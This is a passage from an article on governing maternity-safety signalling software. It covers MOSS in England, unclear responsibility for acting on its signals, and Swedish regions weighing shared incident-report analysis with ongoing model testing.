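Responsibility for acting on signals is not entirely settled in England either. When MOSS started, NHS England was moving oversight of maternity care from local health boards to its regional teams, and each area had to agree on when to make the change. A signal during that period could have gone to two bodies that each thought the other was dealing with it.

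Sweden's regions have not decided whether one of them should run a shared system for the others, or how they would divide the costs of upgrades and faults. Kjellberg and Lundin Lindegren add that someone has to keep testing the model after launch, as with imaging tools.

MOSS was easier to introduce partly because it does little. It can't signal until several babies have died, and it doesn't show what went wrong. Incident reports also describe near misses, so software that reads them might give a warning before anyone is harmed. The Swedish regions could start to test this by recording, during their pilots, what managers did about each pattern the software found.
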